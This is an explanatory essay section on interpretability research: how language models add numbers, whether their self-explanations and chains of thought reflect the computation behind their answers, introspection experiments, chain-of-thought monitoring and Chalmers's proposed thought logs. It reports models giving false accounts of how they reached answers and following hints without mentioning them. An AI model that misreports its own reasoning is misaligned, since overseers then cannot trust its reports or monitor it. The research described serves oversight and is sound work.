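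Researchers agree less about the two lower levels. Ku and colleagues put a network's units and circuits at the implementation level, like the neurons of a brain. *A Mathematical Philosophy* reserves that level for the multiplications and the chips that carry them out, and looks for the algorithm in what the units represent. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, recommended Marr's scheme to stop researchers talking past one another. But according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, one of their examples treated the training procedure as the algorithm, which left no separate level for the steps the trained network had learned.

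These disagreements arise partly because a network's weights have two roles. They are like a program, since they are stored numbers that different chips can read, and like wiring, since they determine which units affect which others. An engineer can keep a cash register's program separate from its wiring, but training a network adjusts both at once. The levels also affect each other more than Marr's account of the cash register would suggest. Holding the attention constant, which looks like a change to the hardware, was enough to replace the Clock with the Pizza.

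This makes the boundary between the lower levels partly conventional, so anyone who uses the terms for a network should specify what they cover. The distinction between task and procedure is just as real, because the Clock and the Pizza do the same task by different steps and would do so on any chip that ran them correctly.

Marr's levels also leave out how a system came to work as it does. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, treats level as one of four ways in which explanations differ, along with the mode of analysis, the period of time an explanation covers, and how widely it generalises. Grokking, one of the paper's two main examples, shows why time matters. The circles explain how the finished network gets 17, and weight decay helps to explain why training produced the circles. Nanda and colleagues had to study the network during training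 to discover the role of weight decay.

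## A language model that adds two numbers and says how

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, which outputs only numbers, a language model can also answer questions about how it adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such answer with the calculation behind it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked it for 36 + 59, it gave 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. But the calculation they traced inside the model looked quite different.

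### Two paths to 95

The model reaches 95 by parallel paths. The researchers describe these paths in terms of features, which are variables they extract from the network's internal states and which often respond to something fairly specific. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a total near 92, though these labels are approximate. Another path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for a total ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

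This method doesn't need a carry. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to choose the right one. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. An estimate of 89 would have given 85, which is ten too low. In the real model, both paths raise the scores of many possible answers at once, and 95 gets the highest total.

The feature for the endings 6 and 9 works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, explains why the model needs such entries. A feature is active when the first number's contribution plus the second's exceeds a threshold. Suppose one feature were active for every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Exchanging the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. These pairs involve the same four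 contributions, so at least one of them would also exceed the threshold, although they add up to 4 and 6. The network therefore can't recognise a total in one step, and first has to recognise particular combinations of inputs.

The same feature is active in texts with no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

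### Tracing the paths

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the layers that do most of the processing within each word or number. This second network has up to 30 million features, but only a few hundred are active at a time. Replacing the original units with these features gives what they call a replacement model.

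The replacement model is a rough copy. In tests on a smaller language model, the copy's most likely next word matched the original's only half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections for the copy's errors and reuse the original's attention patterns, which makes the outputs match exactly on that prompt. They then draw a graph of which features activate which, delete the weak connections, and group similar features by hand. For addition, they could label the features more carefully than usual by checking which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each one.

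A copy can give the right output by the wrong steps, so the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing the corresponding states in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the features for a total near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Reversing the features for the rough sizes of the two numbers weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

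We would expect the answer 98 if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, though, the second change should have given 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Column addition would also give 98 for 39 + 59, so this answer alone is not evidence against carrying. It is better evidence against carrying that the two paths are independent, because in column addition the tens digit depends on whether the ones add up to 10 or more.

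A more direct test would replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2, which don't produce a carry. Column addition would then give 3 for the ones and 3 + 5 = 8 for the tens, making 83, while the two paths would give a number near 92 that ends in 3, which is 93. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a similar test on longer sums. The researchers changed the last digit in a way that should create a carry and checked whether the answer became 572 or 582. They concluded that the circuits for different digits work largely independently, and that the models they studied probably handle carrying somewhere else.

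Sometimes the same method of tracing supports the logical description. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A logical description would be that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the answer is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The step through Texas therefore corresponds to a state inside the model, although the model also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips this step.

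Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture only a small part of what the model does. Since they take the attention patterns as given, they can't explain why the model moves information from one word to another. Their labels for features can also be wrong; before checking the 10,000 sums, they thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented any total ending in 5. The evidence that the two paths affect the answer is therefore better than the evidence that nothing else does, and a weak form of carrying could be among the parts they couldn't interpret.

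### Heuristics and helices

Other researchers who have studied addition in language models disagree about whether the models use an algorithm at all. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models and concluded that they rely on a "bag of heuristics". In the middle and late layers of one of them, Llama3-8B, about 200 units per layer were enough for arithmetic, and 91% of these followed simple rules. One unit, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another rule might apply whenever the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several such rules each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score.

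To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. The models still got many of the covered problems right because other rules also applied to those problems.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three models use a form of the Clock, the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in a network trained on modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent each number by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a line that represents its size. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

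On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the angle for numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the angle for 95.

In their main test, they give the model a problem with the wrong first number. They then replace the model's internal state for that number with the state the helix formula gives for the right one, and measure how far the score of the right answer recovers. In the best layer, the formula's state produced about 86% as much recovery as the model's actual state for the right number. In the model GPT-J, they also identified which layers turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and which later layers read the answer from it. But they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two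 helices, which is the central step of the Clock.

Both groups studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and closely related versions of Llama, so different models can't explain the disagreement. But Nikankin and colleagues asked which problems each unit responds to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark asked how the models represent numbers. A unit that is active whenever the total ends in 5 follows a simple rule, but its activity may depend on the total's position on a circle, in which case both descriptions are true of it.

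Ameisen and colleagues found some support for each account in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of the model's features match the rules in the bag of heuristics, and its precise and approximate paths resemble parts of the Clock. But the rules feed into one another, so the researchers prefer the name "Graph of Heuristics". They also found features that circles don't describe well, such as one for totals that begin with 9. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also tries to connect the two accounts, by following addition through the layers of Llama-3-8B.

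The accounts mostly agree at Peacocke's level 1.5, since in all of them the models use the last digit and the approximate size. They differ on how the models combine this information and on whether one procedure covers every sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods used together, and the helix explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. "It adds" is only roughly true of some of these models, since GPT-J got about a fifth of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums wrong.

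None of these accounts resembles the column addition that children learn at school. This may be partly because the models in both studies read a number such as 36 as a single unit, so they have no separate 3 and 6 to put in columns. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### What the model's reply describes

Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply gives correct instructions for adding 36 and 59. Anyone who follows them gets 95, and the same method works for any whole numbers. The reply could also justify the answer to someone who doubted it.

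But the question "how did you get that?" is about what produced the answer, and the model's explanation is largely false as a reply to it. The part about the ones is the most accurate. The model does combine 6 and 9 in a separate step, but the resulting feature represents a total ending in 5, not the number 15. The researchers found nothing that corresponds to the carried 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1. They also traced the answer within the conversation where they asked for an explanation and found the same features as for the bare sum, so the model hadn't switched to column addition there.

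Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people often describe carrying. Training also strengthened whatever internal steps led to the right answers, whether or not they matched those explanations. If they are right, the model's reply describes how people add, not how the model does, even though it is written in the first person.

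Unlike the rules that MYCIN printed, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation has no known connection to the calculation that produced its answer. Someone who had seen only "36 + 59 = 95" could have written the same explanation. One could test for a connection by changing the calculation, for instance by weakening the size path, and checking whether the explanation changes.

People also give plausible but mistaken accounts of their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that we have little or no direct access to the processes behind our judgements, and usually explain them by citing a cause that seems plausible. In one of their studies, researchers in a shop asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, shoppers preferred the pair on the far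 right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. The direction of the effect may depend on the situation, since *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites several studies in which people preferred items in the middle. The shoppers were still mistaken, because their explanations left out position, which had affected their choices.

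### Detecting an injected concept

Language models may be able to report some of their internal states accurately, even though the report about addition was false. Jack Lindsey, the first author of the addition study, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by putting a known state into a model and asking about it. He recorded the model's internal activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. In a new conversation, he told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the difference to its internal states, and asked whether it noticed one.

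In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed related to loudness or shouting. It gave this reply before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The other models Lindsey tested did worse.

Lindsey set four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. The description must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must affect the description internally, not through the model reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must internally represent being in the state before it describes it. A model made more likely to write "love" might reply "I am thinking about love" even if it had no such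 representation. Lindsey admits that he has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows why accuracy and causal dependence are separate conditions. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model later described it as an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal states before that point, the model described the word as intentional. This claim therefore depended on an earlier internal state and not only on the text, but it was still false because Lindsey had inserted the word.

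He stresses that models usually fail and that the injections put them in a situation unlike any in ordinary use. Even when a model names the right concept, the rest of its description may be invented. A model might also tend to agree that it notices something, so an experiment needs control runs without an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half the trials are controls, and scores detecting an injection separately from naming the right concept.

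Naming a concept is also easier than describing a process. A model might correctly report that it was thinking about 95 without having access to the steps that led to that number.

### Training models to describe themselves

Some researchers have tried to improve such reports by training models on the right answers. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied models that had learned to give particular weights to different attributes when making a choice. In choosing a flat, for example, a model might give the rent twice as much weight as the distance to work. The models could report these weights accurately, and training improved their reports, including those about decisions they had not learned in the experiment. A model could not copy these weights from a textbook, as it could the instructions for adding. However, it might still infer them by predicting which flats it would choose,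 without inspecting the process behind the choice.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their features represent, how their internal states affect one another, and which parts of the input influence the output. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for the models to do fairly well on new questions. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests that models have some useful access to their own states. But the answers treated as correct in training came from existing interpretation methods, so a model could also learn those methods' mistakes.

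In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked which internal states a model can put into words. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how each internal state affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts the model is ready to express. Gurnee and colleagues call these states the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience, a theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the rest of the model's processing to the automatic processes that adjust our posture while we read.

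In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. They are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. A state could be available for a model to describe without being conscious, so the question in their title goes beyond the ability to report. The ability to report a state also doesn't guarantee that the report is true. The J-lens identifies concepts that a state makes the model more likely to express, and "carry the 1" could be among them simply because the conversation is about addition.

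The J-space suggests a possible explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply. If the features for "near 92" affect the answer but lie outside the states that the model can put into words, it could not mention them and would most likely describe the textbook method instead. Researchers could test this by applying the J-lens to the features they have already found for 36 + 59.

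## A reasoning model's written steps: whether they cause its answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59 only after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce it. A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. The model takes its own earlier text as input for each new word, so the written steps could be part of the mechanism, as MYCIN's rules were. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, which makes them better at tasks such as mathematics.

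A chain of thought often looks like a syllogism. People who read it as an explanation tend to confuse two claims: that the text is a valid argument for the answer, and that the text helped cause the answer. A reader can check the first claim by following the argument, but that does not establish the second, because someone can copy an answer from a neighbour and then write out a valid derivation of it. The distinction matters in practice because some researchers treat chains of thought as a way to make models interpretable. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought did so, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

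### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

To find out whether the text affects the answer, researchers change the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways:

- They cut the text short after each sentence and had the model answer at once. If it already gives its final answer, the remaining sentences made no difference to it.
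- They inserted an error and let the model continue from there.
- They had another model reword the text without seeing the question. If the exact wording carried hidden information, accuracy should fall.
- They replaced the text with rows of dots, to see whether extra processing alone improves the answers.

One of their questions concerns an imaginary people, the Huhulians. 30% of them own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, and chose that option. When the researchers' second model changed 24% to 20% in this text, the first model went on to calculate 6%. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The text clearly affected the answer but did not support it, so written steps can cause an answer without being a valid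 argument for it.

The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Rewording the text left accuracy about the same, and the dots did not improve it, so the benefit of a chain of thought probably came from its content. On a set of logic questions, the text often changed the answer but raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

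Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies on its written steps when it can't do the task without them, and their results on addition gave this some support. The steps made less difference to the answers for easy sums, such as 264 + 964, than for long ones, such as 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34. For the long sum, their model wrote down the totals of four pairs (181, 140, 79 and 92) and then added those to get 492. If it had written 191 for the first pair and relied on that total, its answer would have been 502.

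Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern in small models that anyone can download. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

| Questions | Accuracy with no changes | Inserted errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
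| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu changed numbers in the school mathematics problems but inserted false statements in the others, so the comparison is not quite fair. They also tried the missing combinations. False statements in school mathematics led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of error. Training matters too, since a model trained specifically for reasoning followed the errors less often.

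The text may have influenced the model even if the answer did not change. The model may have ignored the error, or it may have noticed it and written a correction such as "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". Jia and Mu had a language model classify the continuations that avoided a wrong answer. Depending on its instructions, it classed between 4% and 89% of them as ignoring the error.

A changed answer can also mislead. Some of the inserted sentences asserted that a wrong option was correct. A person who had worked out the right answer in her head might change her mind after finding such a sentence in her notes, even though the notes had played no part in her original answer.

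Written steps can affect a model's answer without fully describing the mechanism that produces it. When a model writes that 0.24 × 0.3 is 0.072, the result may affect everything that follows, but the text doesn't show how the model multiplied. It could have used parallel paths like those that Lindsey and colleagues found for 36 + 59. Jia and Mu claim to test only whether the text affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues admitted that they had no independent way to find out how the model really reasoned.

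### Which sentences matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested how single sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. They had a reasoning model generate 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, then compared the final answers. In the first group, they counted only the continuations where the model had replaced the sentence with one that meant something different.

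One question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading for 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 needs only three binary digits, 110, so the answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model started converting the number to decimal instead. This gave 419,430, which lies between 2 to the power 18 and 2 to the power 19 and so has 19 binary digits. Continuations that included sentence 13 were much more likely to reach the right answer.

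Cutting the text short immediately after sentence 13 and making the model answer there would have missed the sentence's influence, because the model has written that it will do the conversion but has not yet done it. Across their examples, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than sentences that calculated. The calculations mostly followed from the chosen plan.

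The study used only ten problems, all of which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so its accuracy could rise or fall a lot depending on the text. The paper also notes that a model may have several routes to the same conclusion. A sentence could then be part of the route the model took even if replacing that sentence would not change the answer.

On easier questions, a reasoning model may write much of its text after settling on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from their internal states. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes were often right long before another language model could predict the answer from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the two sets of predictions improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

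Boppana and colleagues also made the models answer early, which gave results similar to those from the probes. Stopping the models as soon as a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the exam questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. But some of the text did reflect the models' reasoning. Passages in which a model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot.

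### Hints that the text leaves out

A model's written steps can help cause its answer and still leave out another cause. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)."

The researchers first had to establish that the models used the hints. According to *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, they showed that models switched to the hinted option significantly more often than to the others. Suppose a model answers B to 100 questions, and that with a hint pointing to A it switches to A on 40 of them and to C and D on 3 each. The hint probably caused most of the 40 switches to A, though a few might have happened anyway. The researchers could then check whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

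The models usually did not mention the hint. In Jia and Mu's summary, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) adds that rewarding correct answers in training improved disclosure only up to a point. Models differ widely in how often they follow a hint without mentioning it. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested eleven models with simple hints. The share of such answers was 3 percentage points above chance in two models and 38 points above chance in GPT-5.5.

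In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such omissions without planting hints, by checking whether models answered ordinary questions consistently. A model might, for example, answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. Something other than the arguments must then be pushing it towards yes. They found that reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

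A text that omits the hint may still affect the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint can influence small choices within the reasoning. For example, a model that has seen the professor's opinion might examine option A first, or resolve a doubtful step in A's favour. Each step would then help to produce the answer, but the text would leave out why the model reasoned that way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) proposes replacing the text with three dots in cases where the model did not mention the hint. If the answer changes, the text was one of its causes.

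### Tasks that a model cannot do without writing

The professor's hint is so simple that a model doesn't need to write about it. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that we should expect the chain of thought to be more informative when the model needs it to work something out. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, whose contents are useful to an observer when the task requires one.

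One of METR's harder clues is a programmer's note that gives the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4002. The phrase, "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet consectetur adipiscing elit", has 47 letters and 7 spaces, so its length is 54 and the answer is 4056. A model can copy the professor's "A" immediately, but to use the programmer's note it has to count the characters and then add, and writing down the 54 helps it do that.

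METR gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, each with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple-choice letters, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. METR also measured whether each model could decipher each clue without writing anything. Among 21,272 responses where the model could not, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

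This standard is less demanding than requiring the model to mention the clue. METR imagines a clue that gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and a model that writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The text misstates where the calculation came from, but it passes because it shows the calculation. The models did not reliably mention the clues, even hard ones. METR had also used an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues, which they otherwise often ignored.

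The text was nevertheless very useful for detecting the use of clues. An automated detector that read it identified 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and wrongly flagged only 3.8% of those that had not. It did nearly as well with easy clues, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when no solution leads up to it.

So the hint experiment and METR's reply are compatible, because a text can be a good record of how a model got from a Latin phrase to 4056 even if it is a poor account of why a model chose A. METR's argument supports expecting some trace of the calculation in the text, but METR acknowledges that people may not be able to read it. Such texts may also become less useful, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

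### A log of beliefs, goals and credences

If a model's own text is incomplete, researchers could try to compile a better record from its internal states. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this thought logging. Each entry in the log would give a proposition and the system's attitude to it, such as belief, goal or credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. His example from chess goes roughly as follows:

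- Goal: to win this game.
- Judgement, with credence 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.
- Action: moving the queen to f8.

This is a practical syllogism with a probability added. Chalmers argues that a list of the concepts active in a system would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could be part of a plan to kill humans or of a rule against it. The attitude matters too, since a system that believes banks often refuse loans to some group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

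The log resembles McCarthy's belief predicate, which also pairs a machine's states with sentences. Like McCarthy, Chalmers would include thermostats. He avoids the dispute over whether they have minds by introducing "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat may then represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. He decides what a state represents by looking at the information it carries about the world and at how the rest of the system uses the state.

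He reviews four methods that might help to produce such a log:

- **Causal tracing.** Researchers disrupt a model's processing of "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restore one internal state at a time to see which brings back "Paris". They can also edit the model so that it answers "Rome" and recommends flying there to see the tower. But the edited model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when someone asks which tower Rome has, so the change is not quite like a change of belief.
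- **Probes.** A probe can tell from the states of a network that plays the board game Othello whether there is a black piece on a given square. When researchers changed those states to indicate a white piece, the network's moves changed to suit. However, each proposition usually needs its own probe, and training one requires knowing when the proposition is true.
- **Sparse auto-encoders.** These networks translate a model's states into features like those that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but they do not generally show how the concepts combine into propositions.
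- **Chains of thought.** These already consist of sentences, and may even include goals and probabilities. Their weakness is that they can be false or incomplete, and they reveal little about systems that do not use them to reason.

All four are better suited to belief than to other attitudes, except for chains of thought, which can mention goals directly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) makes some progress on credences, finding that the probabilities models give when asked are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially in very capable models. Goals are harder, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can be fairly sure an animal wants food but have no such starting point for a language model. Several combinations of beliefs and goals may also predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which combination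 the system has.

Even an accurate log would leave much of the mechanism unexplained. The chess log records a credence of 0.8 but not how the system arrived at it. The logs of a Clock network and a Pizza network could both contain "the answer is 17", although the networks combine their inputs differently. A simple log might not even show which of the states it lists caused the action. For Davidson's man at the pump, it would list his wish for money and his wish for exercise, followed by the pumping.

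Chalmers proposes two additions that would help. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier ones that substantially contributed to it, so the entry for pumping would link to the money. Mechanism logging would add the internal processes responsible for each attitude. He does not expect the log to replace other explanations, and thinks an account of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better than the log does. But he thinks such an account may be too complicated for people to follow, and would not give the system's reasons. For the queen's move, mechanism logging might reveal a search through thousands of possible replies, or units that respond to familiar positions, and the entry "credence 0.8" would be the same in either case.
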